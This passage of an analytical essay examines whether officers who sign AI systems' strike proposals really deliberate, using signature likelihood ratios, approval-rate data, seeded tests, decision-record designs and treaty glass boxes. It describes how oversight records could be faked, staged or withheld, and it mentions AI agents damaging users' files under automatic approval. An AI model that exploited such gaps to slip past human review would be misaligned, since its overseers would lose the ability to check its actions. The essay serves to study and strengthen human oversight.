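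People may also stop objecting when they cannot see that objecting changes anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026) reports on eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The lecturer used the tutors' feedback only once to update the assistant, and the tutors doubted that their corrections mattered. A redesigned interface made the work more interesting but did not remove this doubt. The study was small and no lives were at stake, but an officer who never learns what happened after a refusal would have the same reason to give up.

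### How much a signature adds

Suppose refusals do work. Call a proposal sound if a well-informed reviewer who followed the rules would approve it, and suppose 90 percent of the AI system's proposals are sound. Before anyone signs, the verifier should be 90 percent confident that any given proposal is sound. How much a signature should raise that confidence depends on how often the approver signs sound proposals and how often they sign unsound ones.

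Approver A signs 99 percent of sound proposals and 95 percent of unsound ones. Approver B signs 95 percent of sound proposals and 20 percent of unsound ones. The table shows the results if each receives 1,000 proposals, 900 sound and 100 unsound.

| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals signed | 891 | 855 |
| Unsound proposals signed | 95 | 20 |
| Total signed | 986 | 875 |
| Share of signed proposals that are sound | 90.4% | 97.7% |

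A's signature raises the verifier's confidence by less than half a percentage point, and B's raises it by nearly eight. The signatures are equally valid, because the mathematical check tests only the key and the data.

Multiplying the starting odds by a likelihood ratio gives the same result, and this method works for any starting confidence. The ratio is the rate at which the approver signs sound proposals divided by the rate at which the approver signs unsound ones. It is 99/95, or about 1.04, for A and 95/20, or 4.75, for B. The odds that a proposal is sound are 9 to 1 before the signature. After it, they are about 9.4 to 1 for A and 42.75 to 1 for B, which match the percentages in the table.

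An approver who signs everything has a ratio of exactly 1, so the signature adds no evidence that a proposal is good. The same is true of an approver who decides by coin toss, even though they refuse about half of all proposals. Refusals in a log are therefore evidence of judgment only if the approver refuses bad proposals at a higher rate than good ones.

Although B has better judgment, B refuses 45 sound strikes, compared with A's nine, so a commander who sees only the delayed operations may think A is the better officer.

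### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

An approver's signing rate is informative only alongside an independent estimate of how often the AI system is wrong. A signs 98.6 percent of proposals and B signs 87.5 percent, but a perfect reviewer would also sign 98.6 percent if the system were right 98.6 percent of the time. Suppose an officer approved 97 percent of proposals, and a later inquiry finds that 10 percent were unsound. Even if every refusal was correct, the officer stopped only three of every ten unsound proposals. Ghanem recommends this comparison between refusals and measured errors, and reasons that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it.

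Officials often approve algorithmic advice at very high rates. Since 2007 Spanish police have used a system, VioGén, to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer another attack. The score determines how much protection she receives. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases.

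Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites the 2014 study for the 95 percent figure, but also describes it as the share of *officers* who left scores alone, rather than the share of scores left alone. If every officer changed one score in twenty, 95 percent of scores would be left alone, but no officer would have left them all alone. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, credits the figure to Eticas and gives no newer rate, although the government reformed the system in 2025. The figure is therefore weak evidence about current police practice, though it is good evidence about practice more than a decade ago.

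It also does not show how many scores the officers should have changed. Sanz Gallardo cites an analysis in which 55 of 247 women killed after a police assessment had received a score of low or negligible risk, so some low scores were disastrously wrong. But the system has made nearly three million assessments, and killings are rare. These 55 cases are not enough to tell how many other low scores were wrong, or how many of the errors an officer could have noticed at the time.

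Polish job centers had a similar arrangement from 2014 to 2019. Software sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined the help they could apply for, and a clerk was supposed to make the final decision. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that clerks changed fewer than one category in a hundred. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) explains that the rules made a category difficult to change, so clerks may have left some categories in place for that reason rather than because they agreed with the software.

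The clerks also differed in how they used the tool. Many treated the computer's answer as final, others treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk who got the desired category by choosing suitable answers in the interview would have had no need to override the result, so the override rate would count those cases as agreement even though the clerk had in effect decided them. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, found that policy, organization, professional norms and technology all affected how far caseworkers could oversee it.

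The newest figures cover programmers who use AI agents to write code. These agents ask permission before steps such as running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the share of these requests that users approve at 93 percent in March. By August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97 percent. Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) found that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1 percent of requests over one week.

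Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex, though it adds that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. Its best evidence for reflex is that users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent submitted for approval, so they do refuse when they stop to consider a question. But users may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, users who refuse 3 percent of commands are mostly refusing harmless ones, and their approval rate could stay at 97 percent whether they caught every dangerous command or none.

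Approval rates also change with experience, and again the reason is unclear. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of their reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. The reviewers may have become careless or learned which faults matter, or the code may have improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or haste rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Anthropic's agent turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Counting only approvals would miss those interruptions and make the users look less attentive than they were.

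### Seeded tests

An organization can insert proposals with known right answers, because real ones rarely have them. Airports have done this for decades with a technique called threat image projection. While a screener watches X-ray images of passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to one of them. If the screener flags the bag, a message reveals that the threat was fictional. The system records each hit and miss, which gives supervisors a catch rate even where no real bomb has ever come through.

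The frequency of the fake threats affects the catch rate. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search images for tools among other objects. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Inserting fake threats may therefore keep screeners more alert. But a catch rate measured with frequent fakes will probably be higher than the rate for a real threat that appears once in a career.

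Testing with frequent threats does not guarantee that people will catch them either. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzed about 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or denied an AI agent's commands under time pressure. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the players knew it was a test, yet on average they missed one threat in three. The game is weak evidence about professionals, but it illustrates the problem with scoring only the threats caught. While 35 percent of players caught every threat, only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The others succeeded partly by refusing many safe commands as well. A seeded test for officers therefore needs sound proposals as well as faulty ones, all with known answers.

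Anthropic published a more controlled test in August 2026, along with its decision to make automatic checks the default. It had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

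Anthropic was making a case for replacing these requests, and the testers had no code of their own at risk, so ordinary users might do better. As a rough calculation, if approvers sign 97 percent of sound requests, as Anthropic's users seem to, and 86.4 percent of dangerous ones, as the testers did, the likelihood ratio is about 1.12. An approval would then raise 90 percent confidence that a request is sound to 91 percent, which puts these people much closer to A than to B.

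*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) would give such tests formal consequences for banks. This draft standard grades AI agents by how independently they act, and one grade requires a person to approve every material action. To support that grade, a bank would report how long its reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It would also periodically insert proposals that are wrong but harmless, and block any that a reviewer approves. If the approvals turned out to be reflexive, the agent would count as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Under a similar rule, an aircraft whose officers sign everything would count as one that strikes without human approval.

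Planting fake strike proposals would need more care than planting fake bank transfers. If the officer approved a fake and the software failed to stop it, the strike would kill people, so the fakes should never reach the system that commands the aircraft. The officer must also be unable to tell them from real proposals, which is difficult if whoever writes them always includes the same kind of mistake, such as a wrong building number.

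Even well-hidden tests may contain the wrong faults because, as Ghanem points out, a reviewer can miss a system's own errors more often than planted ones. Ghanem proposes dividing the first miss rate by the second. Suppose B misses 20 percent of planted faults but 60 percent of the AI system's own, because the system's justifications for them are persuasive. The ratio is 3, and B's signature raises confidence in a real proposal to only 93.4 percent instead of 97.7. To calculate the ratio, the army would need a collection of the system's genuine past errors, and such errors are especially hard to establish after a strike.

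Airport screening shows how much results can depend on the choice of test. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators tested the whole checkpoint, including the body searches, while the inserted images test only the person reading the X-ray.

### How many tests are enough

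An officer who refuses all 20 faulty proposals in a seeded test could still have a true miss rate well above zero. Someone who misses one fault in ten has about a 12 percent chance of catching 20 in a row. The usual upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is the miss rate that would produce a perfect score 5 percent of the time. If the miss rate is *m*, the chance of 20 catches is (1 − *m*)²⁰, which equals 5 percent when *m* is 13.9 percent. A perfect score on 20 faulty proposals therefore rules out only miss rates above about 14 percent.

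Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent takes far more tests. At a 1 percent miss rate, the chance of a perfect score is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of tests, which first falls below 5 percent at 299 tests. A single miss raises the number of tests needed to 473.

If one proposal in 20 is a test, an officer would have to review 5,980 proposals to complete 299 tests. At five minutes each, that is nearly 500 hours. The calculation also assumes that the officer performs equally well throughout, but Anthropic's testers became much worse within a single session. A perfect record over two years would average the officer's performance on rested mornings with performance at the ends of long shifts.

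An army could reach the number faster by combining the results of many officers, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's 1,053 tests estimate the group's catch rate to within about two percentage points. But each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the results show very little about any one tester. The pooled figure mostly reflects the army's training and working conditions, so a treaty that requires a particular officer's judgment would still need evidence about that officer.

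Rare, irreversible decisions provide too few cases to measure how often an approver refuses unjustified requests. No US president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so an adviser can't test a president by mixing an unjustified launch request in with a few hundred real ones. Exercises can provide more cases, but a president who knows it is an exercise may decide differently from one who believes missiles are on the way.

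Even a long and excellent test record shows only how an officer usually decides. The officer might have been ill on the afternoon of the strike, or this might have been the one proposal that year that the officer signed without reading. Conversely, approver A may have studied this proposal closely and approved it for good reasons. An officer may also be good at noticing some problems and poor at noticing others, such as a 13:20 report of families in a basement. About one in 44 of the proposals that B signs is unsound, and if B signed the strike on building 4417, B's test record could not show whether that proposal was one of them.

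## What a fuller decision record would contain, and how rivals could check it

The operating state could combine the signature, screen images, times and reasons saved around 14:03 with the officer's test results in one decision record, and show it to the verifier if someone disputes the strike. Regulators and software designers have already listed what records of other kinds of approval should contain.

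### Rules for signed records and logs

In the United States, drug makers and other companies that the Food and Drug Administration regulates must label their electronic signatures. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Signature manifestations* requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. These details must appear on any screen or printout of the record that people read. *General requirements*, in the same code, adds that each signature must belong to one person and never pass to another.

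The meaning of a signature matters most when several people sign. Suppose an analyst signs to confirm that the image of building 4417 is current, a lawyer signs to confirm that a launcher is a lawful target, and the officer signs to confirm that the coordinates match the list. The log would hold three valid signatures on the proposal, though nobody had decided to strike. Labelling each signature with what it confirms would make the missing decision visible. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a proposal for releasing material that AI agents produce, similarly requires each approval to name the kind of decision, the approver's role, the exact version and the time. Nobody may reuse an approval for a different risk unless a policy explicitly allows it.

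The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, the European Commission's *Article 12* page lists the minimum: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The log would name the two people who must separately confirm a match. It need not include how long either person looked or what they compared, since the required times are for the use of the system. The EU adopted the postponement of these rules in May 2026, and they will apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

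### What designers of AI agents want to store

Several 2026 designs for AI agents go further, because an agent can produce consequential actions faster than people can remember approving them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes recording the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. *ANASSA* (2026), a design for agents that work with spatial data, has nearly the same list but replaces "information presented" with "evidence viewed". That is a much larger claim, because a console can save what it displayed but would need at least an eye tracker to provide evidence of what the officer viewed.

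An approver's changes are informative because someone who follows a recommendation blindly has no reason to make any. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) keeps the agent's original output, the approver's edited version, the differences between them and the reason for the changes. A flag shows whether the approver only refined the wording or replaced the decision. On the officer's console, that flag would distinguish correcting a typo in the proposal from postponing the strike until morning.

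*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives a sample record in which a person's reasoning changes the result. In this invented case, software diagnosing a faulty ventilation unit scores a sensor fault at 0.91 and a linkage fault at 0.84. The reviewer rejects one argument for the sensor fault because it does not apply to units with that serial number, and adds that replacing the sensor had not fixed the problem. The sensor fault's score falls to −1.02, and the reviewer authorizes the linkage diagnosis. The record holds the scores before and after, and each reason. It would be hard to produce such a record by clicking through, but a reviewer who agreed with the software after equally careful thought would leave a much less detailed one.

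Other designs require less of the reviewer. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes signed records for software written by AI agents. Each record must include an accountable owner, but naming a reviewer is optional, and in the paper's example the owner and the reviewer have the same email address.

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, suggests stating for every entry what it supports, what it assumes and what it leaves open. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, adds a test for gaps. A record can settle a yes-or-no question only if it contains the facts that determine the answer. Whether a person could have intervened depends on who had the authority to stop the act and how much usable time remained, and ordinary logs contain neither, however well they resist tampering. None of these three papers reports results from real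 use, so their lists are proposals that nobody has yet tested on disputed approvals.

### A record for building 4417

The table applies Brömme's discipline to the officer's strike, using the kinds of evidence examined so far. Its last column gives one way each entry could come about without any deliberation.

| Field | Claim it supports | What it cannot show | How it could arise without deliberation |
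|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the proposal and a single-use number | The officer's key approved this strike and no other | Who used the key | A colleague who knows the PIN signs |
| Name, role and meaning of the signature | The signer's task was to decide whether to strike | Whether the officer noticed the question | The console adds the same words every time |
| Authority at 14:03 | The officer had formal power to approve and refuse | Whether refusing would have cost the officer the post | A commander grants the power and expects a yes |
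| Outside challenge and timestamp | The signing fell between two known moments | When the officer began to read | The officer waits, then signs |
| Versions of the data and the AI model | What the system held, such as the 13:20 report | Whether the console displayed it | Software saves them automatically |
| Screen images and pages opened | What the officer could have seen | Whether the officer took it in | The officer scrolls to the end |
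| First judgment, locked before the AI's recommendation | The officer chose before the console gave advice | How carefully the officer chose | Somebody passes on the recommendation beforehand |
| Alternatives and reasons, typed before signing | These reasons existed before the strike | Whether they influenced the officer | An AI system writes them |
| Changes the officer made | The officer treated at least one detail as open | Whether the officer considered the rest | The officer moves the strike by a minute for show |
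| Answers to questions about the strike | The officer gave correct answers on those points | Whether the officer understood anything else | A colleague supplies the answers |
| Who could recall the aircraft, and until when | A person could have stopped the strike until, say, 14:09 | Whether anybody was watching | Software fills in the entry |
| Workload, refusals and seeded-test results | How the officer usually performs | How the officer performed this time | A careful officer signs this one unread |

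Any single row is easy to satisfy, but making all the rows agree is harder. If the officer types that the last image is from noon, the screen images should show the officer opening that image first. If the officer's reason cites a page the officer never opened, somebody else may have written the reason, or the officer may have learned the fact in a conversation the console did not capture. The officer should get a chance to explain, and a phone log might support the explanation.

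For the officer who signed after 48 seconds, much of this record would be blank or would count against the state. The console would have saved perhaps one page of images, and the officer would have opened no alternatives and had no time to type a reason.

Software can fill in most of the rows without interrupting anyone, but the officer has to supply the first judgment, the reasons and the answers to the console's questions. Ten questions at half a minute each would take five minutes, about as long as an ordinary reader needs for the whole proposal, so the officer should probably answer only one or two.

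### The glass box

A record that satisfies the state's own auditors may not satisfy a rival. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann addressed this problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want a ban on autonomous weapons. They explained that an aircraft under remote control and one that picks its own targets may differ only in software. Armed forces would not let foreign inspectors read that software, and the owner could load a different version after the inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking each attack afterward.

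For the strike on building 4417, the scheme would work as follows:

1. The console saves the video and other data it showed the officer, a camera view of the officer's hands on the controls and of the console, and the commands it received. It also saves codes identifying the officer and the responsible commander. These codes could sit in physical keys that the two people must guard and that the weapon needs in order to work.
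2. The operating state keeps this record. A device called a glass box stores a hash of it, together with the time of the command to attack. The name contrasts with "black box", because inspectors know all of the device's hardware and software.
3. A matching glass box on the aircraft detects the release of the weapon and stores the time and a hash of the aircraft's own data. The console's box sends its hash and time to the aircraft's box, which stores them too.
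4. Inspectors from a treaty body visit periodically, check that the boxes work, and collect the hashes and times.
5. Months later, the treaty body asks for the full record of this strike. It recalculates the hash and compares the result with the one it collected.

If the state had edited the video in the meantime, the hashes would differ. The console's time must also be earlier than the aircraft's, or the officer's command could not have caused the attack. If the aircraft's box holds the console's hash, the two were in contact at about the time of the strike.

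Eleven years later, Altmann (2024) restated the idea in *Verification Is Possible* and added practical details. The treaty body could pick strikes to check at random or in response to a complaint. Grounds for suspicion would include reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. A weapon that destroys itself on impact would send its data to the control station first. States could delay disclosure for months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the records no longer helped an enemy in the fighting. Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote attacks. He writes that engineers still need to develop and test the scheme, and that somebody needs to study systematically how states might cheat.

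Gubrud and Altmann admitted that proving a particular person gave a command "is difficult". They offered a hard-to-forge trail of evidence that a command was given. The camera would show a pair of hands pressing a control, and the codes would show that somebody had the officer's key, so the record could look the same if a colleague had borrowed the key.

The scheme provides much less evidence about understanding. Gubrud and Altmann say the commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment", and must hold fire otherwise. An officer who approves a strike from an AI system's written case would fail that standard even after reading for an hour. But no part of the glass box tests whether the commander met it. The main record covers only a short period up to and including the commands to select and attack, so it would omit an earlier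 hour whether the commander spent it with intelligence staff or doing nothing.

Extending the record would be technically simple. The state could start saving data when the AI system writes the proposal and include every row of the table. A hash has the same length whether it covers ten seconds of video or ten hours, so the boxes would need no more storage. The treaty body would then have better evidence of what the console showed and what the officer did, but it would still have to infer what the officer understood.

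### When the suspect keeps the record

A hash protects a record from later changes, but it doesn't show that the record was true when it was made. If the console fed the box computer-generated video of hands on the controls, the box would store a valid hash of the fake video. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes this limit of any self-report as "the witness is also the suspect". He compares the usual log to an aircraft crew's own logbook. Investigators trust a flight recorder more because its manufacturer seals it and an independent party opens it.

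Sokolov proposes a chip that measures a computer's software as it starts and signs the measurements, along with a hash of the record and a fresh random number from the checker. He tested this with a software imitation of the chip. The checker accepted the unmodified system, detected a change to the measurement that stood for the AI model, and rejected both a reused old signature and a forged record attached to a genuine signature. On the officer's console, a real chip could show that the agreed software was running when the console saved the opening time. The state could then no longer change 14:02:19 to 13:53:07 by secretly installing a different version.

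As Sokolov acknowledges, this moves the question of trust to whoever makes the chip and checks its results. A rival would probably not accept a chip from the operating state's own factory. The two states could build the boxes in batches and let the verifier choose which ones to take apart and which to install. The operating state would then risk discovery every time it tampered with a batch. The chip also measures only its own computer, so the signed measurements would be the same if a commander stood behind the officer and dictated every answer.

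Staging of that kind is the hardest cheat to detect, because everything in the record really happened. The officer opened the pages, waited ten minutes, typed a paragraph and signed, all on instruction. But the boxes seal the hash when the attack command goes out, so the staging has to finish before the strike. Altmann thinks the strongest military motive for letting machines attack on their own is that they react much faster than people. A state that made its aircraft wait ten minutes for a staged review would lose most of that advantage. It could still gain officers who always agree, and the record of a single strike would do little to rule this out. Seeded tests would be better evidence, if the treaty body could plant the faulty proposals itself.

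*Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026), a protocol for authorizing publications, concedes that a valid proof of approval "is not evidence of personal presence". Random visits by inspectors to the operator's console during real shifts would add evidence that no file could contain, although armed forces would probably resist them in wartime.

### Missing records

A state can also delete a record that reflects badly on it. Kainan and Hershman point out that their signed format reveals editing but does not prevent deletion. The glass boxes help because inspectors would already hold a hash and a timestamp for the missing file, and the state would have to explain why it could not produce the record.

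A record that never existed is harder to notice. Brömme proposes measuring completeness as the number of required events with a valid record, divided by the number of required events that should have occurred. This second number must come from an independent source. Suppose the rival state counts 40 strikes on its territory and the operating state can produce sealed records for 38. Completeness is 95 percent, and two strikes need an explanation. If the operating state instead supplied the count from its own log, which listed only those 38 strikes, completeness would be 100 percent.

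Strikes are easier to count than refusals because they leave damage. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) recommends recording rejected requests as well as approved ones, since they show what a system refused and why. However, a state reporting to its rivals could invent refusals to make its officers look independent, or hide them to conceal how often its AI system was wrong. To limit this, the console could send the treaty body a hash of every proposal as soon as the AI system finished writing it. If the body had received 1,000 hashes and the state had carried out 900 strikes, the state would have to give it 100 records of refused or abandoned proposals. The state could still run a second system that sent no hashes, but strikes from that system would have no registered proposals.

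The treaty body would not need to check every strike. If 5 percent of the strikes had no genuine record, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 64 percent of the time, and a sample of 59 would about 95 percent of the time. The state would have to hand over its hashes before it learned which strikes the body had picked, or it could prepare records for only those. Sampling works well for absent or altered files, which inspectors can recognize, but badly for staged ones, which may pass inspection even when sampled.

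*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* treats any act without a record as unauthorized. This would be a strong rule for a treaty, and it resembles the burden of proof that Uber failed to meet. But war destroys consoles and cuts communications, so a state could lose records honestly. One compromise would be to require states to report lost records promptly. A state that reported a destroyed console the next day would be more believable than one that reported it only after the treaty body asked for a file.

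### Secrecy and the officer's privacy

The fullest record would also be the most dangerous to share. The screen images could reveal which of the rival's phones the state had tapped or what the state's own satellites could see, and these secrets may stay sensitive for much longer than a year. Gubrud and Altmann envisaged a state revealing selected details to an inquiry. But if a single hash covers the whole file, the treaty body can't check any details until it has all of it.

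The console could instead hash each field separately and then make one overall hash from the results. To disclose only the officer's typed reasons, the state would hand over that text and the hashes of the other fields. The treaty body would hash the text, combine that hash with the others, and check that the result matched the overall hash. The console would need to add a long random number to each field before hashing it. Otherwise, the body could work out a yes-or-no entry by hashing "yes" and "no" and seeing which matched.

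This protects the content but lets a state mislead by disclosing selectively. It could reveal the officer's careful paragraph of reasons and withhold the page log showing that the officer never opened the report about the basement. The treaty should therefore specify in advance which fields a state must disclose together. The hashes also reveal some information, because the list of times shows when and how often each console ordered attacks.

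Different readers could receive different parts of the record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that records of AI agents should be tamper-evident enough for an audit and minimal enough for privacy. In its scheme, auditors see details such as the versions and permissions in use, while an affected person sees only the action concerning them, its claimed basis, who was responsible and what remedy exists. Relatives of people who died in building 4417 might receive that shorter version, and the state's own inquiry could use the full record.

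Officers have their own reasons to object, because a record with their names, faces, mistakes and test scores could expose them to prosecution or revenge. The treaty body could receive a fixed ID number for each officer instead of a name, which would still let it notice that one person had approved 200 strikes in a week. An intermediary that both states trusted could check that the number belonged to a real officer. Altmann suggests such an intermediary as a first step before any treaty, to hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic.

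Disclosure may also make the record less honest. An officer who expects a rival government to read the reasons will probably write them for that government and leave out doubts such as "I was unsure about the basement, but the window was closing". Those doubts would best show that the officer weighed the decision, but they are also the most useful evidence against the officer.

### Promises without an agreed record

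The best-known promises of human control have no decision record to support them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on how either country would demonstrate that control.

Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, 2026, that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since an officer who signs proposals without reading them is still involved in every strike. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted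 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The promises are still useful because each government can cite the other's public commitment. A state may also keep its commitment for its own reasons, since no leader is likely to want software to start a nuclear war. Gubrud and Altmann observe that states regularly respect some agreements that have no means of checking compliance, such as the ban on blinding lasers.

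Nuclear decisions would also suit the glass boxes poorly. After-the-fact checking works when there are many attacks to sample and a treaty body is still at work a year later, and a nuclear exchange might leave neither. China and the United States would have to examine each other's arrangements in advance, for instance by showing that a launch order requires a person at certain steps, but neither would readily reveal its command system. Even a complete tour of the American system would leave Hering's question unanswered, because the president's codes establish only identity.

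### Better theater, and who takes the blame

Critics of richer records can fairly object that people will learn to fill in whatever fields exist. Ordinary computer users already react this way to too many approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions went ahead on automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. An officer who has to complete twelve fields for every strike might similarly have a machine fill them in.

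However, better information can improve decisions. In an experiment described in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants judged requests from AI agents. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 29 of 120 with the fullest display, while approvals of legitimate requests fell only from 110 of 120 to 103. The likelihood ratio of an approval, calculated as for approvers A and B, rose from about 1.7 to 3.6. If 90 percent of requests were sound, an approval would raise confidence that a request was sound to about 94 percent with the ordinary prompt and 97 percent with the fullest display.

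Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. When the same facts were arranged more clearly, unsafe approvals fell from 39 to 29, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants were not approving strikes, and the experiment tested displays rather than records. The results support showing the officer the consequences, but they give no reason to expect that adding boxes to tick would help.

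A complete record proves less when a state can easily fake one. Suppose careful officers leave a complete record 95 percent of the time, careless ones do so 30 percent of the time, and the verifier initially thinks an officer is equally likely to be either. A complete record then raises the chance that the officer was careful from 50 to about 76 percent. If software helps careless officers fake complete records, so that they produce them 90 percent of the time, the figure is only about 51 percent. An incomplete record still lowers the chance from 50 percent to about 7 percent in the first situation and 33 percent in the second. The risk of faking is therefore a strong objection to treating a complete record as proof of deliberation, but a much weaker objection to using records to find the worst cases.

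Organizations can also make pretence harder. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a design for approving AI-drafted rules on data sharing, limits how many high-risk drafts one approver may handle in a given period. Further drafts wait in a queue, and the organization publishes its length. The design's stated aim is to make approvals of bad drafts difficult, detectable and limited, because it cannot rule them out. If an officer could approve at most 15 strikes in a shift, a commander who wanted 200 would need fourteen officers or would have to break the limit on the record.

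The objection about blame is more serious, because a record can work as intended and still help make the officer a moral crumple zone, unfairly blamed for a failure the officer could not control. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped. Much of the blame fell on the operators.

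The glass-box scheme films the officer's hands but not the engineers who set the AI system's thresholds. Gubrud and Altmann also wrote that neither the commander nor the operator may evade responsibility because of "technical limitations of the system", and that an operator without proper control must refuse to use it. This rule prevents a real danger, people using a machine to escape blame, but it is fair only if the officer can recognize the limitations and refuse safely. An officer whose console left out the 13:20 report could not have known that anything was missing.

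The same record could also clear that officer, if the saved data showed that the report had arrived and the screen images showed that the console never displayed it. The blame would then move to whoever designed the display or decided which reports it left out. For this to happen, the record must also cover other people's decisions: who set the length of the queue, who approved the AI system's version, who chose the minimum reading time, and who ignored earlier complaints about missing reports. Each of those entries should have its own name and signature.

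The officer would also need access to the record. Since the operating state holds the full record, it could use the signature and the video of the officer's hands in a trial and claim that the screen images were lost. A treaty could let an accused officer, as well as the rival state, ask the treaty body to demand the record. The operating state would then have to explain any missing images to someone outside its own chain of command.
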